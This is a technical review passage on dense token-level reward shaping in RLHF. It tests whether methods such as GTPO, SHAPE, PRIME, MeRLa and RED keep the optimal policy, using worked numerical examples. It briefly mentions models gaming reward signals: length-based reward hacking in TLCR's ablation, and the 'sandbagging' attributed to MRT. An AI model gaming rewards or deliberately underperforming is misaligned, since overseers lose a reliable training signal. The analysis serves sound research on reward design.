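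The exception is the label for the turn in which the decisive fact came out. A language model assigns this label after reading the recorded conversation, so later remarks could influence which turn it picks. The credit given to an early turn would then depend on later text, although the totals would still be right.

The Length Value Model treats every token as a small cost. With a discount γ below 1, each token costs 1 − γ, and a response with k tokens to go has a value of −(1 − γᵏ). The value is close to −1 when much text remains and reaches 0 at the end. Zhang and colleagues propose adding

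weight × [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

to the task reward, with Φ equal to the network's prediction and Φ = 0 after the end token. They state the conditions carefully: the shaping and the task must use the same discount, and the potential should stay fixed. They ran no reinforcement learning with it.

RLHF mostly uses γ = 1, but the length network can't, because the penalty for every token and the value of every prefix would then be 0. An engineer can train the network at 0.99 and still use plain differences Φ(s′) − Φ(s) in an undiscounted run, because any fixed function of the prefix can serve as a potential. Copying 0.99 into the shaping term would add 0.01 × |Φ(s′)| at every unfinished prefix. If the predictions are accurate, that adds up to about 0.4 for a 100-token response and 4.0 for a 500-token response, so a signal meant to favour finishing would reward longer responses.

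If done correctly, the shaping keeps the optimal policy, but it is unclear whether it would help. Zhang and colleagues write that it redistributes terminal information over the tokens. However, the network learns only from lengths, so its predictions contain no information about the answer's quality. Early in training, these predictions would push the policy toward tokens that bring the answer closer to its end.

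Ielanskyi and colleagues split a chain of reasoning into segments. After each one they compute the probability that a language model gives to the correct answer, and the probability that it gives to a reference solution. Call the sum of the two Φ. The raw credit for a segment is the change in Φ, much like RED's change in prefix score. (The printed algorithm subtracts the current value from the next one, which doesn't exist for the last segment. The difference should run from the previous value to the current one.)

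In the formula as printed, the reference solution contributes almost nothing. A 200-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Logarithms avoid this problem, and Ielanskyi and colleagues use log-differences in one of their experiments.

Used as shaping rewards, the raw credits would keep the optimal policy if Φ dropped to zero at the end. RREDCoT instead normalizes them over the whole trace and uses them to weight the gradient, which has the problems described earlier. The normalization makes each weight depend on later segments. One version divides each credit by the sum of the credits' absolute values. If Φ goes from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, the credits are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5. Dividing them by 1.1 with their signs intact gives weights that add up to 0.64, but the paper requires them to add up to one. The other version, a softmax,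 meets this requirement but gives a positive weight even to a segment that made the correct answer less likely.

Whether Φ is frozen depends on which model does the scoring. RREDCoT's algorithm uses the model that writes the trace, which changes during training, but its training objective lists a reference model as the input. To turn RREDCoT into shaping, an engineer could compute Φ once per trace, use the raw differences in Φ as rewards, and subtract the last value of Φ before the trace is finished from the final reward. The training algorithm would then have to use reward-to-go.

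### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extend the 1999 theorem to potentials that change while the agent learns. They add the time of arrival to the potential:

F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t),

where t is when the agent reached s and t′ is when it reached s′. The agent pays on departure the same number it received on arrival, so the sum still cancels even if the potential function has changed in between. The potential doesn't have to settle down, and Devlin and Kudenko demonstrate the result with potentials that are random and never converge.

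The condition is easy to break in code. Suppose the program adds a prefix's potential of 0.5 when the model reaches it, then recomputes the potential as 0.3 before subtracting it. The response's total reward is then 0.2 too high. Scoring each batch of responses with one snapshot of the potential prevents this, and the engineer can still update the potential between batches.

The proof sums over infinitely many steps, so it has no final potential. For text, every new version of the potential must be zero on finished responses. RTO's log-ratios don't meet this condition, so updating the DPO model during an RTO run would change the objective. In RS-PPO the same update would not change the optimum, because the last token always cancels the log-ratios.

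The result also doesn't guarantee that a learner compares actions fairly while the potential changes. It concerns exact returns, whereas a learner stores estimates from different times. Suppose the last token can be c, worth 1.0, or d, worth 0.8 (invented numbers). The learner last tried c when the prefix had a potential of 0.5 and recorded 0.5. It last tried d when the potential was 0.1 and recorded 0.7. It now prefers d, although c would be ahead by 0.2 if both were measured under the same potential. Devlin and Kudenko show that a change in potential can temporarily reorder actions compared with a learner that uses the original potential as its initial value estimates. This is why Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial values fails for changing potentials. Devlin and Kudenko expect the disagreement to disappear for a single agent under the usual conditions for convergence.

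PPO avoids the stale comparison if it uses each batch only with that batch's potential, but its critic carries over between batches and, after an update, still predicts values that match the old potential. If the potential of a whole branch has risen by 0.2, the critic overrates every prefix in that branch by 0.2. With λ = 0.95 and a long branch, the token that leads there is overrated by almost 0.2 until the critic adjusts. With λ = 1, the error cancels on average. Zhang and colleagues recommend training the length network first and then freezing it, which is stricter than Devlin and Kudenko's theorem requires but means the critic doesn't have to track a changing potential.

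## Schemes outside the guarantee

Some variants of GRPO replace its single advantage per response with one that varies by token, and other methods reward the model for qualities that the sequence-level reward doesn't measure. Most of these schemes neither use potential-based shaping nor keep each response's total reward equal to its sequence-level reward. Some of the papers still claim that the optimal policy is unchanged, while others make no such claim or change the optimal policy deliberately.

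### Weighting tokens by entropy

The *entropy* of a language model at a prefix measures how widely it spreads probability over the next token. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, take high entropy as a sign of an important decision, such as which theorem to apply. In GTPO, their token-level method, token t of a correct response earns

α₁ + α₂ · dₜ · Hₜ / (sum of Hₜ over the group's correct responses).

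Hₜ is the entropy just before the model picks token t, and dₜ is the number of correct responses that reach position t. The experiments use α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.1. A token in an incorrect response gets −α₁ and a further penalty based on 1/Hₜ, so confident mistakes get the largest penalty.

Tan and colleagues state as a theorem that GTPO "shares the same global optimum as DAPO", a GRPO variant that averages its loss over all the tokens in a batch. The proof starts from the fact that the correct responses' rewards at each position have a fixed average. But the rewards within each correct response have to add up to the same total, which a fixed average across responses does not ensure. For example, if two correct responses have entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 at some position, their tokens there receive rewards of 1.05 and 1.15.

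The rest of the proof assumes that the entropies of correct responses become equal during training. Tan and colleagues argue that they all approach zero, so their ratios approach 1, but two numbers can approach zero and keep any ratio. Entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 still give rewards of 1.05 and 1.15 (ignoring the small constant that the code adds to avoid division by zero). Even if the assumption held, it would only show that the two methods make similar updates late in training, by which time they may have reached different policies.

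### Does reweighting change the optimum?

Ielanskyi and colleagues claim that several GRPO variants change the optimal policy because the token weights within a response don't add up to one. They give DR-GRPO, discussed earlier, and BNPO as examples, and object to the length normalization in both. They don't mention entropy.

By their account, BNPO divides by the number of tokens in the batch, which is the same for every response. A response's own length changes this number only slightly. In a batch of 512 responses averaging 1,000 tokens, making one response 1,000 tokens longer reduces every weight by 0.2%, so the criticism barely applies to BNPO.

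GTPO's weights also fail the sum-to-one test, but its formula has a helpful property. The entropy Hₜ depends only on the prefix, because the trainer measures it before the model draws the token. Let f(s) be the average reward at prefix s when the response turns out correct, and g(s) the average penalty when it doesn't. Neither depends on which token comes next. If p(s,a) is the chance of a correct answer after token a, the token's expected reward is

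p(s,a)·f(s) − [1 − p(s,a)]·g(s) = p(s,a)·[f(s) + g(s)] − g(s).

The final −g(s) is the same for every next token, so it has no effect on the average update. The rest ranks the tokens by their chance of success, as DAPO would. GTPO differs only in learning faster at some prefixes than at others. With large groups, no KL penalty and a model that could adjust each prefix independently, training would still head for policies that always answer correctly, so Tan and colleagues' conclusion is closer to correct than their proof. But a real network shares its parameters across prefixes, so the weights can affect which compromise it reaches between them. A separate KL penalty would also be effectively stronger at prefixes with small weights.

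This result depends on how the program normalizes the rewards. GTPO normalizes correct and incorrect responses separately, subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The formulas give incorrect responses a zero in the list for correct ones, and vice versa, but the accompanying text could be read as leaving those zeros out. Here is one position in an invented group of four responses:

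| | Correct, entropy 0.5 | Correct, entropy 1.5 | Incorrect, entropy 0.5 | Incorrect, entropy 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.05 | 1.15 | −1.15 | −1.05 |
| Advantage with the zeros | 0.91 | 1.09 | −1.09 | −0.91 |
| Advantage without the zeros | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Without the zeros, the advantages depend only on entropy, so the model learns nothing about which answers are correct. This line of code is worth checking in any reimplementation of GTPO.

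GRPO-S, the sequence-level version, uses the average entropy of the whole response. The model's choices affect this average, so the argument above doesn't apply. Suppose one opening leads to correct answers 90% of the time, in responses with half the group's average entropy, and another does so 87% of the time, in responses with 1.5 times the average. Correct answers earn 1.05 after the first opening and 1.15 after the second, and incorrect ones earn about −1.1 after either. The expected rewards are 0.84 and 0.86, so the less accurate opening has the higher expected reward. Tan and colleagues claim that GRPO-S, too, has the same optimum as DAPO, but this example shows that it doesn't.

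Their training runs also penalize long correct answers to easy questions by up to half a point. That changes the objective on purpose.

### SHAPE: potential differences with a length cost

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, want reasoning models to solve mathematics problems with fewer tokens. They cut each chain of reasoning into segments at points of high entropy. At every boundary, the trainer makes the model stop and answer several times, with a limit of around 16 tokens per attempt. The potential Φ is the share of these attempts that are correct. A segment that leads from s to s′ gets the advantage

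A = R + α·[γ(L)·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)].

R is the final outcome, which we take to be 1 or 0, and α is 0.3. The discount γ(L) falls from 1 to 0.9 as the segment length L grows.

Ai and colleagues cite the 1999 theorem but acknowledge that a variable discount departs from it. They call strict preservation of the original policy "suboptimal" because the original objective does not penalize long answers. They instead claim *task consistency*, meaning that correct solutions always earn more than incorrect ones, whatever their length. At α = 0.3 this holds even for individual segments, since a segment in a correct solution gets at least 0.7 and one in an incorrect solution gets at most 0.3. But training may still favor a policy with shorter answers and a slightly lower success rate. The length discount can reduce a segment's reward by up to 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, as much as a drop of three percentage points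 in the success rate would when the potentials are equal.

They describe this cost as a tax in proportion to Φ(s), so that a breakthrough from a hopeless position goes almost untaxed. The exact expression is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′),

so the tax actually falls on the potential that the segment reaches. A long segment that raises Φ from 0 to 0.9 loses 0.09 before multiplication by α.

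SHAPE can change the ranking of segments even at γ = 1. Ordinary shaping adds up all the later potential differences, which leaves only −αΦ(s), but SHAPE gives each segment only its own difference. This can cause misranking because Φ measures success when the model has to answer at once. If Φ were the chance of eventual success, R and Φ(s′) would rank segments in the same order, and the difference would be harmless. In an invented example, a prefix has Φ = 0.2. One segment leads to a correct answer 80% of the time but leaves Φ at 0.2. Another succeeds only 70% of the time but raises Φ to 0.6. Their expected advantages are 0.80 and 0.82, so SHAPE favours the worse segment.

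An earlier method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), avoids this problem. As Ai and colleagues describe it, a segment's advantage is R + α·[R − Φ(s)]. The potential Φ(s) is evaluated before the segment, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the ranking. They object that MRT encourages "sandbagging", in which a model gets into bad positions to collect a larger bonus for recovering. The formula gives no such incentive on average, because the segment that creates the bad position doesn't receive the later bonus. If sandbagging does occur, shared parameters or sampling noise are more likely causes.

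SHAPE then multiplies each segment's advantage by a token weight, which is higher where the entropy is above the segment's average. Unlike GTPO's weights, these depend on later tokens, because the average covers the whole segment. A token can therefore gain weight because low-entropy text follows it. If a token with an 80% chance of success gets a weight of 0.9 and one with a 60% chance gets 1.3, the outcome part of the advantage averages 0.72 for the first and 0.78 for the second, so the token with the lower chance of success ranks higher. Clipping the weights limits how often this can happen.

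### Token rewards trained on separate labels

Zhang's survey separates methods that assign credit for an outcome from those that supply a related signal. *TLCR* (2024), short for token-level continuous reward, belongs to the second group because its rewards come from new labels and replace the sequence-level score. To get the labels, it has GPT-4 revise a rejected response with as few edits as possible, using the preferred response as a guide. Tokens that GPT-4 removes or replaces are labeled negative, tokens it adds are positive, and the rest are neutral. A discriminator then learns to predict these labels. If it gives a token probability D of being positive, the token's reward is 2D − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1.

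Each reward depends only on the prefix and the new token, so PPO's reward-to-go compares tokens consistently. But the rewards don't add up to the original score, and their total can grow with length. A 50-token answer averaging 0.3 per token gets 15, while a 100-token answer averaging 0.2 gets 20. In an ablation, the model wrote longer responses when the researchers removed all the negative rewards and shorter ones when they removed the positive rewards. They call both results reward hacking.

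With both positive and negative rewards, the trained model scored 4.13 on the ordinary reward model, nearly as high as the 4.28 scored by a model that PPO had trained directly on that score, even though the two training targets differ. *TLCR* supports its method with benchmark results and doesn't rely on policy invariance.

### PRIME: a bonus on top of the outcome

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, a method that adds a token reward to the outcome reward. PRIME builds on a result from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed that the token-level terms of an outcome reward model in the form of a log-ratio of two language models can serve as process rewards without any step labels. PRIME gives each token a log-ratio reward like RTO's, with a reward model π_φ in place of the DPO model. It trains π_φ on whether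 answers are correct and updates it throughout the run.

The bonuses depend only on the prefix and the new token, but their sum varies between responses, and this can change the ranking. Suppose a prompt has two possible three-token responses, with these invented rewards:

| | Outcome | Token bonuses | Sum of bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
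| Incorrect answer | 0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Cui and colleagues train without a KL penalty, so the optimal policy for these totals would always give the incorrect answer. The ranking changes whenever the gap between the bonus sums outweighs the gap between the original scores. Subtracting each answer's bonus sum at the last token, as RS-PPO does, would restore the totals to 1 and 0.

PRIME's online updates provide some protection. The training loss treats the sum of a response's bonuses as the log-odds that the answer is correct, so a sum of 1.6 for a wrong answer means an estimated 83% chance that it is correct. As the policy writes that answer more often, the checker keeps marking it wrong and the updates lower its sum. Once its sum exceeds the correct answer's by less than 1, the ranking is right again, whereas with a frozen π_φ the error would remain. Cui and colleagues cite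 this kind of over-optimization as their main reason to keep updating the reward model.

PRIME's baseline creates a length bias because it subtracts a mean from every token reward. The mean is the average bonus per token in the other responses. If it is 0.002, adding 500 tokens with no bonus of their own lowers a response's total reward by 1, which is as much as a correct answer adds.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related objection from work on the PURE method, that summing imperfect process rewards compounds their errors and a model can learn to exploit steps with spuriously high rewards. Cui and colleagues argue for PRIME on the basis of performance and efficiency, so the example doesn't contradict any theorem of theirs.

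### MeRLa: a learned bonus and the 1999 theorem

MeRLa does come with a theorem. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the concern that a fixed reward model gives similar scores to answers of different quality. A small network reads a frozen model's vectors for the prompt and the finished response and produces a number M(x,y). The new reward is

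r(x,y) + α·M(x,y), with α = 0.3.

Before RLHF begins, the network trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses from 64 auxiliary tasks, so that the combined reward ranks the preferred response higher. Another part of the training loss, the *conservation loss*, pulls M toward the form

Σₜ [γφ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₋₁)],

where φ is a potential on prefixes. Chu's Theorem 1 says that an M of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof sketch notes that the sum telescopes to a term that depends only on the first and last states, and concludes that this term doesn't depend on the policy.

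But the last state is the finished response, which the policy chooses. At γ = 1 the sum equals φ(sₙ) − φ(x). If φ is zero at the prompt and at every unfinished prefix, and equals M(x,y) at the finished response, then the sum is M(x,y), so every possible M has the required form. Two responses that score 1.0 and 0.8 could have M values of 0 and 1, which would reverse their ranking.

The conservation loss therefore can't provide the guarantee, even at zero. Chu reports a final loss of 0.0034 and lists as a limitation that invariance is exact only when the loss is zero, but the M in this example could have zero loss and still reverse the ranking.

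Requiring φ to be zero at the end would make the theorem true, but it would also prevent the network from improving the reward model's ranking. At γ = 1, M would reduce to −φ(x), which is the same for the preferred and rejected responses, so it would cancel when training compares them and leave the ranking unchanged.

Chu also infers from the theorem that MeRLa can't reduce performance, whatever reward model it starts from. This wouldn't follow even if the shaping were valid, since a poor potential can slow learning. In practice, MeRLa applies M once per response, so it isn't a dense reward, and Chu leaves token-level shaping for future work. MeRLa is better described as a second reward model that corrects the first, which may well be useful.

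### S2T-RLHF: equal totals on paper

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, divide the score among sentences before dividing it among tokens. They argue that people judge whole claims and instructions, so splitting a noisy score directly over tokens can amplify the noise. They present the method as a way to stabilize training. Their only claim about the rewards is that the total stays the same.

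To find a sentence's share, the trainer replaces the sentence with several variants and records how the score and the sentence's vector change. A regression summarizes these changes as an *influence vector*, the direction in which changes to the sentence raise the score. A calculation based on Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory for dividing a fixed amount, then gives each sentence a positive utility uᵢ and the share

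uᵢ / (u₁ + … + u_K) · r(x,y).

A small network splits each sentence's share among its tokens, again with positive weights that add up to one. The token rewards therefore add up to r(x,y), so the optimal policy for whole responses stays the same. These rewards have no potential function, because each share depends on the finished response. Reward-to-go would have the same problem here as with ABC and SCAR.

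The bargaining step can also give credit to a sentence that made the response worse. In the simplest case, where the influence vectors are perpendicular, the equations reduce to uᵢ = |vᵢ|, the length of the sentence's vector, which stays the same if the vector is reversed. If three sentences have vectors of length 1, 1 and 2, the third gets half the score, even if replacing it with any of the variants would have improved the response.

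Chen and colleagues' code multiplies PPO's advantages by clipped weights instead of assigning the token rewards as this scheme does. The equal-totals result concerns rewards, so it doesn't cover these multipliers, which depend on later text as SHAPE's do. The network that splits the sentence shares also keeps training alongside the policy, so a given response's weights can change during the run.

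### Changing the target on purpose

An unchanged optimal policy is only desirable if the original reward is worth optimizing. If a reward model overrates flattery, a dense reward that preserves the optimal policy will still train the model to flatter. Cui and colleagues note that an outcome reward gives full marks to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. A process reward that ranks such a response below a sound solution changes the objective, and that is a reason to use it. The same is true of SHAPE's preference for short answers. These schemes should be judged by whether the new reward describes better behaviour than the old one, which potential-based shaping can't establish.

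*When LLM Reward Design Fails* explicitly makes this trade. It studies reward code that language models write for grid-world agents and simulated robots, not RLHF. The generated rewards may include penalties for standing still and bonuses for milestones such as picking up a key. The paper explains that giving a bonus only once stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which route the agent prefers. It claims no guarantee for its own rewards and uses the 1999 theorem only as a contrast.

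## What the reported experiments show about invariance

Chan et al., Li et al., Koo et al. and Cao et al. trained language models on their dense rewards and compared them with models trained on the ordinary sparse reward. The dense rewards usually led to higher scores, which is a good reason to try them. But higher scores are very weak evidence that a dense reward keeps the optimal policy, because a reward with a different optimum could also produce them.

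### The scores

Every run in this table used PPO. The first column gives the method each paper introduced, and the SHAP rows come from Koo and colleagues.

| Paper on | Task | Model trained | Runs | Sparse | Uniform | ABC | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Film reviews | GPT-2 | 10 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 | (ABC) |
| ABC | Reddit summaries | GPT-J 6B | not listed | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 | (ABC) |
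| ABC | Helpful dialogue | OpenLLaMA 7B | not listed | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 | (ABC) |
| RED | Nectar questions | LLaMA 7B | not listed | 1.455 | – | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| RED | Nectar questions | LLaMA3 8B | not listed | 3.965 | – | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| RED | Nectar questions | Qwen2.5 7B | not listed | 4.155 | – | – | 4.504 |
| RED | Reddit summaries | LLaMA 7B | not listed | 0.218 | – | 0.151 | 0.222 |
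| RED | Reddit summaries | LLaMA3 8B | not listed | 1.883 | – | 1.682 | 1.986 |
| RED | Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 7B | not listed | 0.623 | – | – | 1.668 |
| SHAP | Helpful dialogue | OpenLLaMA 7B | not listed | 5.94 | – | 6.24 | 5.91 |
| SHAP | Ultrafeedback instructions | Llama 3.2 3B | not listed | 4.35 | – | 4.42 | 4.46 |
| SCAR | Film reviews | GPT-2 small | 5 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| SCAR | Reddit summaries | Pythia 1B | 5 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
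| SCAR | Helpful dialogue | OpenLLaMA 7B | 5 | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

Chan and colleagues report averages over all of training, while the other figures come from test prompts after training. A model that learns faster gets a higher average even if it ends at the same level. On film reviews, ABC needed fewer than half the steps to reach the sparse runs' best score, so part of its lead comes from speed, though it also finished higher. On summaries, the 95% intervals overlap (9.18 ± 0.17 against 9.03 ± 0.13).

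Most rows use different reward models, so their scores aren't comparable. The three dialogue rows are an exception because all three groups started from OpenLLaMA 7B and used the same 3-billion-parameter reward model and Anthropic dataset. ABC scored 0.77 higher than the sparse reward in its own paper and 0.30 higher in Koo and colleagues' experiments, but 0.34 lower in Cao and colleagues'. Koo's and Cao's groups both measured test scores, but their sparse baselines differ by 0.99. So the details of the training setup seem to matter more here than the choice between ABC and a sparse reward.

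Cao and colleagues' error bars are hard to interpret. In the full table, which Zhang reprints, the dialogue scores have a ± of 0.01 or less. Scores from five separately trained 7-billion-parameter models would rarely be that close, so the ± may measure something narrower, such as the uncertainty of the evaluation. ABC's film-review score is 8.48 ± 1.60. If that ± is a standard deviation over five seeds, the standard error is about 0.72, only slightly smaller than SCAR's lead of 0.79.

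### What a higher or lower score can mean

J is the original objective, including the KL penalty. Training is finite, so a run normally ends before reaching the optimal policy, whichever reward it uses.

If the model trained on the dense reward ends with a higher J than the one trained on the sparse reward, the sparse run had not reached the maximum of J. This doesn't show that the dense reward keeps the optimal policy, because a dense reward that changes the optimum could produce the same result. Suppose the best possible J is 10 and the sparse run stops at 6. A dense reward whose own optimum has a J of 8 could still produce the model with the higher J.

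A lower J for the dense run could mean that its target is wrong, its gradient is biased, or it learned badly.

This makes the invariance claim very hard to refute with score tables. Chan and colleagues wrote that they didn't necessarily expect large gains in final performance, because the optimal policies should be the same. When ABC finished higher on film reviews, they suggested that it had found a better local optimum. Koo and colleagues also expected no significant improvement from their attributions alone. Both a tie and a win are consistent with the claim, and anyone can blame a loss on poor optimization.

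The scores also leave out the KL penalty, which is part of J. On Nectar's training prompts, the LLaMA model trained with RED scored 3.345 and the one trained with the sparse reward scored 2.156, a lead of 1.19. With Li and colleagues' KL coefficient of 0.02, an extra KL divergence of about 59 would cancel that lead. Their training curves show that the RED model did move further from the reference. If it moved less than 59 further, it was the better model by the sparse run's own objective, so the sparse run was well short of its optimum. (They also add a supervised loss on example answers, which a full comparison would have to include.)

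Koo and colleagues' results give a rough measure of how much scores vary for reasons other than a change in the optimal policy. Their search found weights for a mix of SHAP and LIME that scored 6.58 on dialogue. When they allowed attention into the mix, the score fell to 5.74, although the search could have given attention a weight of zero. If every mix has the same optimal policy, as they claim, then the whole difference of 0.84 comes from the search and the training. That difference is larger than the gap between their sparse run and any of their dense runs. They attribute the drop to having too few trials for the larger search.

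Several of the groups also had a language model judge the answers. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the judge preferred ABC to the sparse reward 69% of the time. Koo and colleagues' SHAP model got a slightly lower reward-model score than their sparse one, but it won 54% of the judge's comparisons with the starting model, against 49% for the sparse one. These results are encouraging for answer quality, but they don't test invariance, which concerns the policy that is best according to the reward model, regardless of a judge's preferences.

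### Where ABC does worse than the sparse reward

ABC scored below sparse PPO in all four of Li and colleagues' comparisons. With LLaMA3 on Nectar, its final score was 2.482, slightly below the model's 2.513 before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues think attention weights don't capture what the reward model rewards, and so misguide the policy.

That may be right, but the bias in the reward-to-go gradient or a badly tuned critic would also produce low scores. A single final score can't show which is the cause. Longer training and a more accurate critic should fix poor optimization but not the bias.

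Response lengths might show whether ABC changes the optimal policy. If ABC shares the uniform split's length bias, it should push toward shorter answers when scores are negative and longer ones when they are positive. The LLaMA model's score on Nectar began at −1.845 and was still −0.428 after training with ABC, so most of its scores were probably negative. The LLaMA3 model's score stayed near 2.5. If ABC made LLaMA's answers shorter and LLaMA3's longer than sparse PPO did, that would be hard to attribute to chance in optimization.

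### RED's noise test

To support the claim that a redistribution doesn't have to be optimal to work, Li and colleagues added random noise to RED's token rewards on Nectar, for every token except the last. The noise had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of α·σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the token rewards in that response. They subtracted the sum of the noise from the last token's reward, which kept the total reward the same. Even at α = 1, PPO with the noisy rewards beat PPO with the sparse reward.

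This is a fairly severe test of noise, because in a 200-token response at α = 1, the correction at the last token has a standard deviation of √199 × σ, or about 14σ.

But the noise carries no information about which tokens come later, so it doesn't bias the gradient. Let N be the sum of the noise on the tokens before token k. The noise from token k onward cancels within the reward-to-go, because the last token pays it back. The last token also pays back N, so the reward-to-go at token k is

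(RED's reward-to-go without noise) − N.

On average, −N doesn't affect the comparison between next tokens, just like the earlier credit C in the policy-gradient derivation. Li and colleagues compute σ from the finished response, so the size of N depends on later tokens. But N still has mean zero for every response, so the average update stays the same.

ABC's credits depend on later tokens, and their effect doesn't average out. The noise test didn't include any credits that depend on later tokens, so it supports only the conclusion that PPO can tolerate a lot of random error in rewards that are otherwise valid shaping. Li and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from it.

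A small change to the test could check the objection to reward-to-go. The trainer could give the first token a bonus of 1 whenever the finished response is longer than 100 tokens, and subtract 1 at the last token. Each response's total reward would stay the same, and so would the optimal policy. But in responses longer than 100 tokens, every token after the first would have a reward-to-go that is 1 lower. If PPO then produced shorter answers, the objection would hold in practice. As a control, the trainer could add 1 at the first token of every response and subtract it at the last, which should make no difference once the critic has adjusted.

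### The leave-one-out puzzle

Li and colleagues also combined RED and ABC with RLOO, sampling four responses per prompt. Neither dense reward should make a difference if RLOO weights tokens by whole-response totals, as it usually does. Yet the scores for LLaMA differ:

| | RLOO | RLOO with RED | RLOO with ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, training prompts | 1.264 | 0.298 | not listed |
| Nectar, test prompts | −0.079 | 0.253 | −0.724 |
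| Reddit summaries, training prompts | 0.192 | 0.189 | not listed |
| Reddit summaries, test prompts | 0.202 | 0.205 | 0.197 |

Chance may explain the differences. If the program used whole-response totals, the runs in each row were repeats of the same experiment with different random samples. The scores for summaries fit this well, differing by no more than 0.008. Nectar had only 5,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, against 92,846 for summaries, so its runs may have been less stable. The order of the Nectar scores also reverses, with RED almost a point behind on the training prompts and a third of a point ahead on the test prompts.

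If chance is the explanation, the RLOO runs give a rough idea of the noise in the PPO results. Two of them differ by 0.33 on Nectar's test prompts, so RED's lead of 0.35 with Qwen2.5 may mean very little. Its leads of 2.02 with LLaMA and 1.66 with LLaMA3 are harder to dismiss. (PPO and RLOO need not be equally noisy, of course.)

The other explanation is that the program didn't use whole-response totals. Li and colleagues write that their token rewards work with any reinforcement-learning algorithm and are typically used to estimate advantages, but their pseudocode stops just before that step. If each token received its reward-to-go, RED's gradient would still be correct on average, though with a different amount of noise, while ABC's would be biased, which would fit its last place on Nectar. If each token received only its own credit, RED would become short-sighted too.

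The experiment with two reward models doesn't settle the matter either. Adding RED to RLOO raised the helpfulness score from 1.326 to 2.270 and the harm score from 0.852 to 2.049, which are large changes for a method that should have no effect. But the reward, half the helpfulness score minus half the harm score, fell only from 0.24 to 0.11. Raising both scores by similar amounts barely changes the reward, so training would do little to stop a run from drifting in that direction by chance.

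Someone with the code could easily check whether the program uses whole-response totals by computing the RLOO update on one batch of responses with and without RED. If it does, the two updates must agree except for rounding error.

The RED variant that spreads the prompt's score over the tokens has a lower test score than RED (2.772 against 3.475), which Li and colleagues take as evidence for their treatment of the prompt. On the training prompts, though, the two are practically equal, at 3.339 and 3.345. The difference appears only on new prompts, which a theorem about the training objective doesn't cover.

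### Tests that would bear on the claim

The four groups compared trained models. To test invariance more directly, one would compare optimal policies or gradients.

The cleanest way to test invariance is to make the set of responses small enough to list. With four allowed words and responses of exactly five words, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 responses, and a real reward model can score all of them. Allowing a blank as a fifth option at each position gives 5⁵ = 3,125 texts, and scoring those is enough to compute exact Shapley values for every response. The formula for π∗ gives the optimal policy. The experimenter can also compute exact gradients by summing over all 1,024 responses, which removes sampling noise and critic error.

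RED should then converge to π∗. ABC's mixed form and SCAR should also converge to it if every token's weight is the whole-response total, but generally not if the weight is the reward-to-go. The KL divergence between the policy each method reaches and π∗ would show how much the bias matters with real attention weights and real Shapley values. However, five-word answers from a four-word vocabulary are very unlike the text that reward models normally score, so the bias could be larger or smaller in ordinary responses.

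Comparing gradients at a fixed policy works with ordinary responses. The experimenter freezes a language model, samples many responses from it, and computes for each one the term that reward-to-go leaves out:

Σₖ ∇log π(yₖ|sₖ₋₁) · (c₁ + … + cₖ₋₁).

For RED, the average of this term approaches zero as the sample grows. For ABC and SCAR, it should generally approach a nonzero value. If that value is small compared with the full gradient, the bias hardly matters in practice. If the gradients with and without the term point in clearly different directions, the term is pushing PPO toward the wrong policy. Language model gradients are noisy, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many responses, so this measurement could take a lot of compute. Repeating it at several stages of training would also be useful, because the bias depends on the policy.

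Comparisons of full training runs should account for KL divergence from the reference policy. Chan et al. (ABC) and Cao et al. (SCAR) each plot reward against KL divergence for film reviews. ABC earned more reward than its sparse baseline at almost every level of divergence, and SCAR also did better than its sparse baseline. Their gains on this task therefore don't come only from drifting further from the reference policy.

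Matching the KL divergence isn't enough to test invariance. ABC's additive form doubles the score, which moves the optimum to higher reward and divergence along the same best trade-off curve, so two models compared at equal divergence would look the same. To detect the change, the experimenter has to fix β, train until neither run improves, and compare J between the runs. Chan and colleagues used a controller that changes β during training, so their runs may have ended with different values of β and therefore different objectives.

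A related test exists for AI agents. To measure how much a step changed the outcome, Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, went back to individual decisions in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, sampled other actions the agent might have taken, and let each attempt continue to its end. None of the credit signals in the audit, which included scores from a language-model judge and the agent's own confidence, did better than chance at identifying the steps that mattered.

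That tests whether credit is accurate, and a reward can fail it and still keep the optimal policy, as RED would with random prefix scores. But the same replays could test for the gradient bias in text. The experimenter would try several next tokens from a given prefix, let the model finish each response many times, and compare the average score with the average reward-to-go for each token. With RED, the two would differ by the same amount for every token. With ABC or SCAR, the experimenter could count how often the reward-to-go is higher for the token that leads to worse responses.
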